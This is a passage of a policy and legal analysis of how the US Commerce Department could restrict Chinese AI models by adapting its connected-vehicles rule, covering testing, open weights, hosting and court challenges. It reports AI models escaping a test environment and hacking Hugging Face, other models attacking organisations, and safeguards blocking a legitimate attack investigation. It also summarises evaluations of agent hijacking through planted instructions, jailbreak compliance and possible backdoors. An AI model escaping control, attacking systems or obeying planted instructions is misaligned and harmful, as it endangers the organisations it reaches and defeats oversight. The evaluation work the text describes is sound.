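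In arguing against an outright ban, Uren cited an example from that month at Hugging Face, an American platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI models had escaped from a test environment and hacked the company. When its staff tried to analyse the attack with leading American models, safeguards blocked them because the models could not distinguish the investigation from an attack. The company then ran Z.ai's GLM 5.2 on its own machines and worked through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours.

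The objection in the coalition's letter is weaker against a rule limited to Chinese models, because other open models would remain available. How much weaker depends on how good those models are. Axios judged in July that powerful American open models were "limited at best".

Anthropic did not sign the letter. Three days later it published its own position, summarised in *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026). The company said it had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models", but it wanted the government to stop industrial-scale distillation. The Next Web had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI were pushing hardest for restrictions on Chinese models. OpenAI later signed the coalition's letter.

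### Remler's proposal

Daniel Remler, who had led AI diplomacy at the State Department, proposed the vehicles rule as a model in Just Security in August 2026. He opposed an immediate ban and wanted the government to proceed in three stages.

1. **Test.** The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), Commerce's AI testing body, would examine Chinese models quickly and publish the results. Remler recalled that it had tested DeepSeek-R1 within a week of release, only for Commerce to leave the results unpublished for months. He wanted regular joint tests with allies, so that Beijing would find it harder to dismiss the findings as protectionism. He estimated that $60 million a year would pay for a robust programme.
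2. **Set standards.** Commerce's standards agency would define a trustworthy model, using measurements such as how easily attackers can manipulate it, whether it contains backdoors and how closely it follows a foreign adversary's ideology. Cloud providers and large customers would adopt the standards voluntarily, and government purchasing rules would follow.
3. **Restrict.** Commerce would use the ICTS power to bar American firms from hosting Chinese models or sending traffic to Chinese developers' servers.

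For this last stage, Remler offered two precedents. Commerce could follow the Kaspersky case and name individual developers, such as Moonshot, because of their ties to Chinese security services, or it could follow the vehicles rule and ban a category of models. Test results would then determine the ban's scope: "which models, which developers, and for which uses."

Both versions would require more evidence than the precedents did. Commerce banned Kaspersky without having to prove any special tie to the intelligence services, and BIS did not set the scope of the car ban by testing products. Published tests would help Commerce answer the complaint that its fears are hypothetical.

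The standards would also raise the question, which BIS avoided with cars, of whether to allow a Chinese product that meets them. Remler wrote that any model meeting the standards, "American or foreign", would count as safe, although he thought no current Chinese model would come close. The vehicles rule bans a Chinese supplier's software however well it performs. A drafter who follows Remler would therefore have to exempt Chinese models that meet the standards, or explain why a model that the government considers safe remains illegal.

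Remler warned that a rushed ban was "bound to fail". It would come too late for weights already downloaded, and without published evidence it would look arbitrary to businesses and allies. He did not see an ICTS rule as the main remedy, and thought that tighter chip controls and closer coordination among American developers would do more lasting damage to China's AI companies.

### One safety test for every model

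Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* proposed instead that every sufficiently capable model would have to pass the same tests before entering the US market, whether it came from China's Moonshot or America's OpenAI. The tests would cover cyberattacks, biological weapons and escape from human control. Regulators could withdraw a model if later testing revealed a new danger. An industry body under government supervision might run the tests, or CAISI might oversee a network of private auditors.

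The argument for equal treatment is that these dangers do not depend on where a developer is based. OpenAI's models had just hacked Hugging Face, and Anthropic had reported that its own models had attacked three organisations. Restricting only Chinese models in the name of safety would therefore be "a smokescreen for protectionism". China would have little reason to object to testing, since it already requires developers to submit public AI services for a review that covers their political content.

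But the three tests would miss many of the risks the ICTS power is meant to address. A model could pass all of them and still contain a hidden backdoor, and its developer could still hand users' data to the Chinese government. Remler's tests check for backdoors, but even they cannot show what a government might later order a company to do. Commerce also could not use its ICTS power to impose a universal test, because that power covers only suppliers with ties to a foreign adversary, so Congress would probably have to pass a new law.

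### The position in late 2026

The administration has continued to restrict foreign technology, often without relying on Commerce to write the rules. In August Trump ordered potential restrictions on foreign electric power equipment and gave the Energy Department until 24 December to write the regulations. White & Case's *President Trump orders potential restrictions on certain foreign electric power equipment* noted that the order resembles the ICTS programme, which could serve as a guide. On 15 November BIS issued a rule on remote access to advanced American chips, which it said the Treasury and the National Security Council had written (BIS, 2026). That rule is an export control and does not restrict Americans' use of Chinese models.

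Most recently, the Treasury and Kratsios's office have discussed making companies disclose on their websites that they use Chinese AI, according to a Reuters report published by AsiaOne on 20 November, *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026). The aim is to discourage use without new restrictions that might anger industry or Beijing. It was unclear whether the plan had much support or would become a formal rule.

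The disclosure plan would affect companies such as Airbnb, whose customer service agent uses Alibaba's Qwen. Airbnb said it mostly uses American models and runs the Chinese ones only through approved American providers. Two House committee chairmen had already written to Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of Cursor about their use of Chinese AI. One of the chairmen, John Moolenaar, welcomed the plan.

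A disclosure rule would avoid the startups' main objection, because they could keep using the models. Customers would learn little about risk, however, if the rule treated Qwen on an American server the same as a service hosted in China. Remler had already dismissed labels as meaningless without public test results to explain them. As of the Reuters report, officials had not carried out the threats of sanctions and Entity List designations that followed Kimi K3's release. In October the three most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives developers access to many AI models, were all Chinese.

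## Writing an AI version: the choice at each step

BIS has not explained how the wording of its vehicles rule would apply to a general-purpose AI model. Unsourced statements below about such models are inferences from the rule's text, which BIS or a court could interpret differently.

### The risk finding

BIS had to base its case for the car rule on what the technology could do and what the Chinese government could compel companies to do. For AI models, Commerce also has test results from its own staff.

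In September 2025 CAISI, the department's AI testing centre, published an evaluation comparing three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. Some tests concerned agent hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions in an email, website or other material that an AI agent reads while working for its user. Agents built on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, were on average 12 times more likely than leading American models to follow such instructions. The hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away login details in a simulated environment. When CAISI used a common jailbreak, a way of wording a prompt to get round a model's refusals, R1-0528 complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models.

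These weaknesses persist on American machines. CAISI tested downloaded weights, not DeepSeek's own service, according to Ticong's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (2025). But the weaknesses probably don't come from Chinese control. Z.ai is also a Chinese developer, yet CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that none of 31 publicly known hijacking attacks worked against its model. GLM-5.2 also resisted attacks tailored to it for longer than the other open models tested, though not for as long as closed American models. Resistance to hijacking therefore seems to depend on engineering. If Commerce based a ban on poor resistance, a well-built Chinese model would have a good claim to an exemption, and the ban would not apply to vulnerable American models because the ICTS power does not cover them.

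Weak refusals are an even poorer basis. CAISI notes that anyone who runs an open-weight model can remove its safeguards, whoever made it. The American user is also not the main person at risk. In *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Britain's AI Security Institute and CAISI had Moonshot's Kimi K3 attack a simulated corporate network, and it did not refuse. It completed the 32-step attack in one of ten attempts and reached step 17 on average, while the strongest American models averaged 28.5. A criminal abroad could use Kimi K3 this way even if no American company hosted it. The test covered only cyber skills, so Commerce cannot use it to judge how easily others can hijack Kimi K3.

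Political content has a clearer link to Beijing, since Chinese law requires AI services to uphold "core socialist values". CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier Moonshot model, agreed with about 26 per cent of Communist Party talking points when asked in Chinese and 7 per cent in English. Remler wrote in Just Security that CAISI had found this alignment deepening with every new Chinese model, in every language. Kimi K2 Thinking doesn't fit that description, because in Chinese it was about as censored as DeepSeek's R1-0528, which came out months earlier.

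The security company CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) tested whether political details in a prompt affect the security of the code DeepSeek-R1 writes. Researchers ran the model from its raw weights on 50 coding tasks, pairing each task with 121 descriptions of the customer and running each pair five times. A second AI model graded the code. With no description, 19 per cent of the code was vulnerable, compared with 27.2 per cent when the customer was an industrial control system in Tibet.

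Each description produced 250 answers, so if the baseline also rests on 250, that difference is only about two standard errors. With 121 descriptions, chance alone could produce one or two differences of that size, although CrowdStrike reported that several were statistically significant. The refusals are stronger evidence. R1 declined 45 per cent of requests to write code for Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, while Western models almost always complied. CrowdStrike thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had deliberately trained the model to write insecure code, and suggested that training it to satisfy Chinese content rules might have had this side effect.

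None of these findings involves a planted backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that a developer trains into a model for later use. Yet a backdoor is the risk that best fits the ICTS power, because Beijing could order one and it would remain in the model even on an American server. BIS did not need proof of sabotage for cars, and Commerce could make the same argument here. The argument is weaker for model weights, though, because Moonshot would have to plant everything before publication, whereas a car supplier can send a malicious update during a crisis.

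Commerce's best answer is that new releases work like updates. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026 and, according to NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI, GLM-5.3 on 14 August. A company that adopts each new version gives the developer another opportunity to change the model it uses every few months. Commerce doesn't need this argument for a service run from China, because the developer receives the data and controls the model throughout.

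### Four forms of a Chinese model

A drafter adapting the vehicles rule to AI models would have to return to the broader ICTS definitions, which include electronic transmission, licensing and use. In the Federal Register text of the vehicles rule, importing means bringing an article into US customs territory and a sale requires a price, so a free download is neither an import nor a sale. BIS also left cloud infrastructure out of the rule, though it said it might regulate it later.

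| Form | Transaction to ban | Supplier with Chinese ties | Way out through the open-source exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's service, run from China | Americans' use of the service | DeepSeek | None: users receive answers, not code |
| Kimi K3 on a US cloud | The host's use of the weights and sale of access | Moonshot | None: no full source code, and a restrictive licence |
| A US company's fine-tuned Qwen | The company's download and use of the weights | Alibaba, for the original model | None, unless Alibaba publishes far more than weights |
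| A US product with a Chinese model inside | Sale of the product | The model's developer | None, for the same reason |

**Kimi K3 on an American cloud.** Moonshot's licence makes this case easier for Commerce. A business that sells access to models "must enter into a separate agreement with Moonshot AI" before any commercial use if it and its affiliates take in more than $20 million over 12 months (quoted in Willison, *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, 2026). The newsletter Interconnected called the threshold "comically low", since almost every cloud platform that resells models exceeds it.

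The foreign interest that IEEPA requires is also easy to find. A large host would have a contract with Moonshot and perhaps a revenue-sharing deal. Outlook Business reported that Moonshot was seeking such deals with American technology companies. Databricks, an American data company, already offers Kimi models in its own service and describes them in its terms as "proprietary models developed by Moonshot". A small host below the threshold has only the standard licence, so the foreign interest is weaker, but BIS's definition still covers it.

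If an American company fine-tunes Alibaba's Qwen, meaning it trains the model further on its own data, it is unclear who "developed" the result. The vehicles rule treats a whole driving-software package as Chinese if a Chinese company wrote one module. By analogy, the fine-tuned model would be Chinese however much work the American company did. But a carmaker can replace a module separately, while fine-tuning can alter weights (the model's internal numbers) throughout the model. An AI rule should therefore state explicitly whether a model trained from Chinese weights counts as Chinese, and whether any amount of further training changes that.

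A product with a Chinese model inside is the closest case to the vehicles rule, which bans the sale of a finished car because of software inside it. One example is Composer 2.5, the coding model of the American company Cursor. According to Digital Applied's *Kimi K2.5* (2026), Cursor built it on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, with about a quarter of the computing going into that base and the rest into Cursor's own training. Under a zero threshold like BIS's, Composer would count as Chinese.

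Deciding which products to cover is harder. BIS could name two systems in a car, but a language model can be part of almost any software. One workable approach would be to limit the rule by function, for example to agents that can run code or use passwords without a person approving each step, since hijacking those does the most harm. The rule would also have to cover products that call a model on someone else's server. Otherwise a company could avoid the ban by moving the model from its product to the cloud.

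### Open weights and the open-source exclusion

The open-source exclusion depends on human-readable source code, but a model's weights are billions of numbers that nobody can read as instructions. Most open-weight models would also fail BIS's requirement to share all their training data. Kimi K3's licence also restricts large hosts, while the exclusion requires that users be free to use and redistribute the software. Willison noted that Moonshot calls the model "open weight" and never "open source".

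A developer's lawyer might argue that the weights are data, and that the software is only the short program that runs them, which is often fully open. If a court agreed, the weights would fall outside the definition of software and the ban would not cover its main target. A drafter can prevent this by naming model weights in the definition. The drafter should also move the requirement to share training data into the rule's text, because it now appears only in BIS's explanation.

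Regulators would have to decide whether to keep the open-source exclusion at all. BIS exempted open-source software because anyone can inspect it for malicious code, but inspection gives much less assurance for a model than for ordinary code. CrowdStrike had R1's complete weights and could read its written reasoning, yet could not determine why the model's code got worse. If a Chinese developer also published its training data and code, outsiders could check far more, but they would still have to establish that the data had produced the weights.

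### Older versions and derivatives

The connected vehicles rule exempts older code that its Chinese supplier no longer alters. If an AI rule copied this exemption, it would cover every Chinese model whose weights were published before the cut-off. Old car software eventually needs its supplier's help, but a Chinese developer such as Moonshot never has to change weights it has already published. Those models would therefore stay legal indefinitely, and American companies could keep improving them on their own.

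The exemption for existing models would matter less as they aged. CAISI estimated in 2026 that the best American models led the best Chinese ones by about eight months, and a frozen Chinese model would fall further behind each year. The exemption may be acceptable if the main worry is dependence on future releases, but if Commerce believes that existing models contain backdoors, it cannot justify exempting them.

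Models derived from Chinese ones complicate any cut-off. DeepSeek made a smaller version of R1 by training Llama, a model from the American company Meta, on R1's answers. CrowdStrike found that this smaller model often had even stronger political biases than R1. If an American company did the same thing, its model might acquire the biases, but a ban on Chinese weights wouldn't cover it because it would contain none. A broader ban on anything trained on the output of Chinese models would be close to impossible to apply, since that output is now all over the internet.

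### Proof of origin

A carmaker that files a Declaration of Conformity must have records showing the author, date, component name and supplier of every proprietary addition to its covered software. A model file contains no such record, so an AI declaration would have to name the base model, the companies that trained it further and any model whose answers served as training data. Each company in the chain would keep its training logs for inspection.

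Honest companies could do this, at least for new models, but a dishonest one could download Qwen, train it further, rename it and certify it as American. BIS could compare the suspect model's weights with published Chinese weights, but more training makes the resemblance harder to detect. The buyer of a finished product usually can't see the weights.

A ban might also remove some of the existing evidence of which companies use a model, because they would have a strong reason to hide illegal use. The licence for Kimi K2 requires very large commercial users to display the model's name, and Digital Applied reported a similar clause for K2.5.

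BIS decided that a software update alone does not require a carmaker to revise its declaration. An AI rule should not copy this, because updating a model to a new version can change all of its behaviour. At a minimum, a change of base model should require a new declaration.

### Downloaded copies and the phase-in

A ban cannot recall model weights once they have been released. The UK AI Security Institute's Frontier AI Trends Report explains that people can copy released models, strip out their safeguards and run them on private systems "beyond monitoring". To enforce a ban on private use, the government would have to search people's computers for the files.

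The vehicles rule avoids the equivalent problem by regulating manufacturers and importers rather than drivers. An AI rule could likewise regulate hosts and sellers. This would work best for the largest models. Kimi K3's weights take up 1.56 terabytes, and analysts cited by Outlook Business expected few users to run it themselves because of the cost. Most businesses would lose access if American clouds stopped offering it. The approach would do much less against small models. The Llama-based version of R1 has 70 billion parameters, one fortieth of Kimi K3's total, and many companies can run a model of that size on their own machines.

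If an AI rule took as long to write and phase in as the vehicles rule, a list of particular models would be out of date before the ban began. The rule should define its targets by developer and type, so that it covers new releases automatically. A long notice period would also give everyone time to download any models they want to keep. Commerce could instead follow the Kaspersky ban by stopping new hosting contracts quickly and giving companies that already have a Chinese model in their products longer to replace and retest it.

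### Authorizations

BIS bases its decision on a specific authorization for cars partly on how far the applicant can prevent the Chinese government from influencing the software's design and development. An American company hosting Kimi K3 cannot do that, because Moonshot has already finished designing the model. The company can only limit the harm the model might cause, for example by keeping it away from passwords and the open internet, testing each version, and having a person review the code it writes. If an AI rule copied BIS's criterion unchanged, regulators would refuse nearly every application.

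Applicants may offer little evidence at first. Just Security reported that Microsoft was the only major cloud provider that had publicly claimed to have tested a specific Chinese model, DeepSeek-R1. Microsoft now says in its documentation that models it does not sell directly, including the Chinese open-weight ones, "have not been evaluated by Microsoft".

The rule could also vary by use, banning the software for power grids and defence contractors while granting a general authorization for ordinary business. Remler thinks this boundary is unstable because code that a model writes for a startup may later end up with a defence contractor. That objection is good for coding tools but weaker for, say, a customer service agent.

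Security research needs a general authorization from the first day. CrowdStrike could not have done its study without R1's weights, and CAISI downloads Chinese models from Hugging Face for its own tests. Without that authorization, the ban would stop private researchers from producing the evidence that Commerce needs to defend it.

### The legal challenge

Challengers would probably begin with the informational materials exemption in IEEPA, arguing that a published file of weights is information. BIS would probably reply, as it did for cars, that the exemption protects only expressive material. On this view, weights are functional because they make a computer do something. That reply is persuasive for a network that steers a car, but less so for a language model, whose function is to produce text. CAISI's figures on Party talking points would help the challengers, because the government would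 have trouble arguing that a model's output is not expressive after measuring the political views in it.

Commerce's better defence is to regulate conduct. A rule could leave Americans free to download, study, publish and discuss Chinese weights, and forbid only hosting them or selling services built on them. Commerce could also argue that no information crosses a border when an American server responds to an American customer. But the TikTok prohibitions of 2020 also covered hosting and other business dealings, and two judges blocked them. A hosting ban would be effective because few people can run Kimi K3 without a cloud provider, but a court that looks at practical effects, as Judge Beetlestone did, would count that against the ban.

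A separate First Amendment objection applies whichever statute the government uses. Moonshot has no First Amendment rights because it is a foreign company abroad, but its American users and hosts do. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court protected Americans' right to receive Communist propaganda by post. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that source code is protected speech because programmers use it to exchange ideas. That reasoning fits model weights poorly, since people do not write or read them. The government can also regulate even protected code for what it does. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another federal appeals court upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs.

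The most useful precedent for the government is *TikTok v. Garland* (2025). The Supreme Court upheld a law that barred American companies from distributing or hosting TikTok unless ByteDance sold it. The Court assumed that the First Amendment applied, used intermediate scrutiny, and held that keeping Americans' data from China was a sufficient aim. Because Congress had passed a new law, IEEPA's exemption was not at issue. The data argument applies directly to DeepSeek's service hosted in China, but not to Kimi K3 on an American server, which sends no data to Moonshot. For Kimi K3, Commerce would have to rely on the risk of sabotage, where its published evidence is weakest.

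A drafter should therefore put the two bans in separate provisions, each with its own risk finding. The vehicles rule has a severability clause, which is meant to keep the rest of the rule in force if a court strikes down one part. With a similar clause, a ban on services run from China could survive even if a court struck down the ban on hosting weights.
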